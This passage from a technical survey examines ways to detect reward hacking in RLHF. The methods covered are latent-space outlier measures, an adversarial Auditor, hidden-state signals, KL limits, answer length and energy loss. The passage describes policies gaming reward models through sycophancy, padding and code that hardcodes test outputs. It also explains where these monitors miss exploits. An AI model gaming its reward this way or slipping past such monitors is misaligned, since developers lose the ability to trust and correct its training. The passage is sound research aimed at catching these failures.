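The last dataset consists of short tasks whose prompts contain an exploitable scoring rule, so it is one of the closest to rubric-based training. Detection was worse when the answer format changed. A detector trained on multiple-choice examples scored 0.999 on new multiple-choice examples but 0.492 on free text, which is no better than guessing. A high score on familiar data is therefore little evidence that a detector will work on a new policy.

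About half of the transcripts in the main experiment contained an exploit, but very few answers would early in a real run. Qwen 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean transcripts, and its overall accuracy implies that it caught about 90% of the exploits. If 1% of a policy's answers were exploits, only about one flag in five would be correct. A developer could instead track the share of answers flagged at each checkpoint, which would rise from 3.5% to about 4.4% as exploits rose from none to 1% of answers. Detecting that change reliably takes roughly 8,000 answers per checkpoint, which is feasible with a cheap model. But the calculation assumes the false-positive rate stays constant throughout the run. If the detector tends to flag long lists and the policy starts writing more of them for good reasons, the share of flagged answers will rise anyway.

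## Outliers in latent space and other signals from inside the run

A reward model turns each answer into an internal vector, a long list of numbers, before reducing it to a single score. Two answers with the same score can have very different vectors, so the vectors may show that a policy has started to get its score in a new way. A developer needs access to a model's internals to look for such a change, but doesn't need gold ratings during the run.

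### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model can use anything that helps it predict the annotators' choices, including accidental features of the training data. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove such features by forcing the reward model to compress each answer into a short vector S. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text of the answers, Y is the annotator's choice, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours vectors that predict the choice. The second penalises whatever else the vectors retain about the text, and β sets the size of the penalty.

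Neither term can be calculated exactly, so the researchers use an approximation. For every dimension of S, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draws a value from that normal distribution. A small network then turns the vector into a score. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence between each answer's distribution and a standard normal one. For a single dimension, this divergence is

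½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every answer carries no information and adds nothing to the penalty. An answer with μ = 2 and σ = 1 in a dimension adds 2 nats. Training therefore makes answers deviate from μ = 0 and σ = 1 only where this improves the predicted choices enough to outweigh the penalty, which produces a compact latent space where most answers lie close together. The best settings in the paper were 128 dimensions and a β of 0.1.

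The bottleneck removes only information that doesn't help predict the labels. If annotators consistently favour confident answers, confidence predicts their choices, so it stays in the vector.

Gold reward fell late in training with a standard reward model but kept rising with the InfoRM reward model, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These results come from a synthetic gold setup with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

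### The Cluster Separation Index

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna policy on human preference data, using a standard reward model, and passed its answers through InfoRM. Many of the vectors lay far from those of the starting model's answers, and GPT-4 judged most of these distant answers to be over-optimised. The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures the separation in three steps:

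1. Group the trained policy's vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins neighbouring points into clusters without needing to know how many there are.
2. Find the centre of each cluster and its distance to the nearest vector from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

For example, if 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If 20 of them later form a separate cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 6 = 160.

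On a set of prompts asking for help, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower when the policy trained on InfoRM's own scores. Miao and colleagues saw similar jumps on prompts from 16 datasets, which shows that the change in the policy's answers extended well beyond one kind of prompt. These are not 16 independent training runs, because the datasets supplied test prompts for the same trained policies.

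The index measures outliers, so its jumps are almost guaranteed to coincide with the appearance of outliers. The paper presents this agreement as evidence of accurate detection. A better test would compare the index with gold reward. The simulated runs had a gold curve, but the researchers plotted the index only for the runs on human data, which had none.

How the index is calculated also causes problems. It is a sum, so doubling the number of test prompts roughly doubles it. It depends on the distance to the nearest starting answer, so one odd answer from the starting model can hide a cluster. In the example above, a starting answer at a distance of 1 from the new cluster's centre would reduce the index from 160 to 60. DBSCAN also leaves isolated points unclustered, and the published pseudocode appears to treat all of them as one extra cluster. Outliers on opposite sides of the normal answers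 could then have their centre in the middle of those answers, where the distance is close to zero.

Miao and colleagues propose stopping a run when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. If the index has changed by 3 on average between checks, a change of more than 30 stops the run. A steady rise of 30 at every check would never stop it, because the average change would also be 30. They don't report a run that the rule stopped, and they acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay.

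### Counting outliers with Mahalanobis distance

The same team replaced the index in a longer successor paper. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far each answer lies from the starting model's answers as a group, allowing for how much those answers normally vary in each direction. If the starting answers have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an answer s is

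D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated dimensions, with a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 1 and 4. An answer at (3, 2) has D² = 3²/1 + 2²/4 = 10. An answer at (2, 3) is equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its D² is 2²/1 + 3²/4 = 6.25, because it deviates more in the dimension where starting answers vary more.

If the starting answers are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. In two dimensions, 1% of starting answers have a D² above 9.21. The answer at (3, 2) is above this cut-off, so it counts as an outlier, but the one at (2, 3) doesn't. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's answers above the cut-off. For an unchanged policy, the MOP should be about 1%.

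The researchers trained policies built on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested them on prompts from 15 datasets. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. GPT-4 also compared the policies' answers with the starting models', and policies trained with a standard reward model won less often later in training. The two signals broadly agree, which is better evidence for MOP than there was for the CSI.

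In a test with Llama 2, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked from the others. Euclidean distance left the two groups overlapping heavily, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all answers. This counts somewhat against the CSI, which uses Euclidean distance, although the index measures distances from clusters instead of single answers.

The expected 1% is only approximate. The researchers discard the starting model's answers furthest from the mean to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution. This shrinks the estimated variances and increases every other answer's measured distance from the mean. If the filter removed the outermost 5% in two dimensions, about 2% of the starting model's own answers would exceed the 1% cut-off. The researchers also transform the vectors before the test in a way that makes hacked answers stand out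 more. Instead of relying on the theoretical 1%, a developer could measure MOP on fresh answers from the starting model and use that as the baseline.

MOP can also miss a large change that affects every answer. With 128 dimensions, the starting answers have an average D² of 128, and the 1% cut-off is about 168. Suppose training shifts every answer by two standard deviations in one direction, perhaps towards flattery. A typical answer is now further in that direction than about 98% of the starting answers were, but MOP rises only from 1% to about 2%, because the other 127 dimensions contribute most of D². This calculation leaves out the extra transformation. Comparing the average vectors of the two groups would reveal the shift with a few dozen answers, though it would also reveal every change the developer wanted.

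Miao and colleagues then use the distance as a penalty, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. Policies trained this way had a consistently low MOP, as one would expect from penalising the distance directly. As with an ensemble's variance penalty, a signal that enters the reward is no longer an independent check.

### Unusual answers and bad answers

Both papers use GPT-4 to decide which answers are hacked. Its instructions list familiar failures, such as excessive caution, ignoring the user's request, and repetitive or meaningless text. The results therefore show that InfoRM's latent space separates fairly obvious failures from ordinary answers. They reveal little about subtle failures, such as a plausible false claim, because the instructions don't cover them. GPT-4 also supplied the win rates, so both checks share its biases.

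An outlier is an answer unlike the starting model's, and some of these answers are improvements. If the starting model answers maths problems in one line and the trained policy learns to work through them carefully, the new answers could all be outliers. Such false alarms are more likely when the starting model is weak, because the policy then has to move further from it to become good.

The opposite error, where bad answers look normal in latent space, may be worse. For instance, a policy can agree with a user's mistake in its usual tone. If the annotators didn't check facts, their labels contain little information about truth, so the bottleneck isn't trained to preserve that information, and better compression won't help the detector catch such answers.

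The method also requires a particular kind of reward model. In both papers, the researchers looked for the same pattern in the latent space of a standard reward model and found that many outliers were not hacked answers. A developer who trains a policy against a standard reward model would also have to train InfoRM, just to use as a monitor. This second reward model, probably trained on the same preference data, would share some of the first one's blind spots.

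### Training a classifier on the reward model's vectors

Even if hacked answers aren't outliers in a standard reward model, its vectors may contain information that distinguishes them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier, the Auditor, to find it. The Auditor takes the vector the reward model produces just before its score and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good.

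Its training examples of bad answers come from a second policy, the Hacker, which earns reward for a high proxy score and for fooling the Auditor. Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is bad, so the researchers select those that score highly in a suspicious way. For each prompt they have a preferred and a rejected answer, and they compute

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. C is the cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's vector space, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers score 1, 3 and 5, then G is 1. If C is 0.2, S is 0.8 and the answer is a strong candidate. If C is 0.9, the answer has improved in much the same way as the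 preferred one, and S is 0.1.

The researchers tested the Auditor on sycophancy, excessive length and cheating in code, such as writing a program that contains the expected test outputs. For 500 good and 500 exploitative answers, all with high proxy scores, the average ratings were:

| Method | Good answers | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
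| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

This comparison may be confounded because the good answers came from the preference dataset, whereas the Auditor had learned what bad answers look like from the Hacker's output. The Auditor could therefore partly be detecting where an answer came from instead of how good it is. Comparing good and bad answers from the same policy would settle the question. However, Beigi and colleagues also used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary training. With Llama 3.1, this cut the sycophancy rate from 67.6% to 36.4% while hardly changing helpfulness. The Auditor must therefore be detecting more than a policy's style, or it would have suppressed good and bad answers alike.

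The Auditor's reported accuracy varies between tests. In one, its AUROC averaged 0.82 over the three kinds of exploit. In another, it misclassified 4% to 9% of good and exploitative answers, depending on the exploit. Those error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 to 0.90, since AUROC can't be lower than the product of the shares of good and exploitative answers classified correctly. The second test was presumably easier, and a developer should expect accuracy closer to that in the first.

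During training, the share of answers in the high-scoring region that the Auditor flagged as exploitative reached 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for code. A developer could track this share much like MOP. The code figure is lower than the 56.9% cheating rate that GPT-4 detected after ordinary training, so the share may be more useful for following a trend than for estimating how common an exploit is.

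An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognised excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code was weak, at 0.55 to 0.62. The method may therefore miss exploits unlike those it was trained on, which are the ones developers most need to be warned about. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that it may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data.

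Their coding experiment has a firmer standard than most work on chat models, because programs can be run against tests that the policy never sees. In the sycophancy runs, true performance diverged from the proxy only after long training. In the coding runs, proxy reward accelerated and true performance collapsed soon after the policy learned to exploit the training tests. A monitor that checks every few hundred steps might be enough for the first kind of failure but too slow for the second.

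### Hidden states of the policy

The policy also has internal vectors, usually called hidden states. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared these hidden states for pairs of answers with known preference labels. Two answers with the same label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and the difference grew in the deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also tended to have closer reward-model scores.

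R2M feeds the policy's current hidden states into the reward model throughout training. It updates only a small added component and the scoring layer, using the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected pair. On a standard chat benchmark, adding R2M to an ordinary reinforcement-learning method raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points.

This is evidence that hidden states contain information about preferences, but it doesn't establish a way to detect over-optimisation. The hidden states were related to human labels and to reward-model scores, so the result can't show what happens on answers where the two disagree. The updates also add no new human judgements. If the reward model ranks a flattering answer first, the update treats that answer as preferred.

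### Why one KL limit cannot fit every run

KL distance is much easier to monitor, because most training code already calculates it. But it can't serve as a universal stopping rule, because a policy that gives only the best tenth of the starting model's answers is just as far from that model as one that gives only the worst tenth.

KL distance also accumulates over the length of an answer. If a policy diverges from the initial policy by an average of 0.1 nats per token, its KL distance is 5 nats for 50-token summaries and 40 nats for 400-token answers. This may be one reason KL distances vary so much between studies.

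A suitable limit also depends on the reward model. In Miao and colleagues' simulated runs, a limit chosen for the standard reward model would have stopped the InfoRM run while its gold reward was still rising.

Even a single policy may need different limits for different prompts. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 compared Llama 2 policies trained on InfoRM's scores, with and without a KL penalty, against a common opponent that used the latent-distance penalty:

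| Training | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost | Harmlessness prompts, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 24.2% / 28.2% | 16.3% / 39.2% |
| KL penalty | 13.0% / 57.0% | 24.2% / 30.0% |

The KL penalty made the policy worse on helpfulness prompts and better on harmlessness prompts. The other three models showed the same pattern. So a limit that prevents over-optimisation on one kind of request can hold back real improvement on another.

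KL distance is more useful within one project. If the reward model, prompts and training settings stay the same, researchers can use human ratings of an earlier run to estimate the distance at which to start checking the next run closely. Like Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, this method depends on outside knowledge of the proxy's error.

### Answer length

Longer answers are among the easiest symptoms to see. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that greater length accounted for most of the reward gained in ordinary RLHF. Training on a reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement over the starting models. Length can rise in a run that evaluators consider successful, so a rise doesn't show that the policy has passed its peak.

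In length experiments by Beigi and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average answer of a Llama 3.1 policy from 142 tokens to 341. Overlap with reference summaries rose slightly, from 22.8 to 24.1, and GPT-4o preferred the longer answers to the starting model's in 56.2% of comparisons. But a policy trained with the Auditor did better on both measures with answers averaging only 157 tokens. Much of the first policy's extra length was therefore unnecessary.

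A developer can also calculate how much of the proxy gain comes from longer answers. Suppose 70% of the starting model's answers are short, with an average score of 1.0, and 30% are long, with an average of 2.0. After training, 20% are short and average 1.1, while 80% are long and average 2.1. The overall average rises from 1.3 to 1.9. Only 0.1 of that gain comes from higher scores among answers of similar length, and the other 0.5 comes from writing more long answers. If people would not value the extra length, most of the apparent progress is doubtful. The calculation needs no new labels, but people still have to judge whether the extra length is worth having.

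Response length doesn't reveal exploits that leave it unchanged. A policy can use the same number of words to agree with a mistaken user as to correct them, and a program that cheats on its tests can be shorter than an honest solution.

### Energy loss

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), Miao's team also proposed a signal from the policy's final layer. They define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and energy loss as the energy entering the final layer minus the energy leaving it. If the energy is 900 going in and 850 coming out, the loss is 50.

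Energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning, and an excessive rise accompanied reward hacking. The researchers link higher energy loss to answers that depend less on the prompt. They prove that, under certain conditions, it lowers an upper limit on how relevant an answer can be to its context. Relevance doesn't necessarily fall when this limit does, since the answers may already have been well below it.

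Like the self-internalisation gap, energy loss comes from the policy alone. It needs no second model or stored answers, so it takes fewer resources than MOP or a trained Auditor. However, energy loss also rises in healthy training, so a developer has to decide how much is excessive. Hidden states differ in scale between models, so a threshold from one model can't simply be applied to another. The evidence for energy loss and the evidence for latent outliers also depend on the same GPT-4 procedure for labelling hacked answers, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if different judges had checked them.
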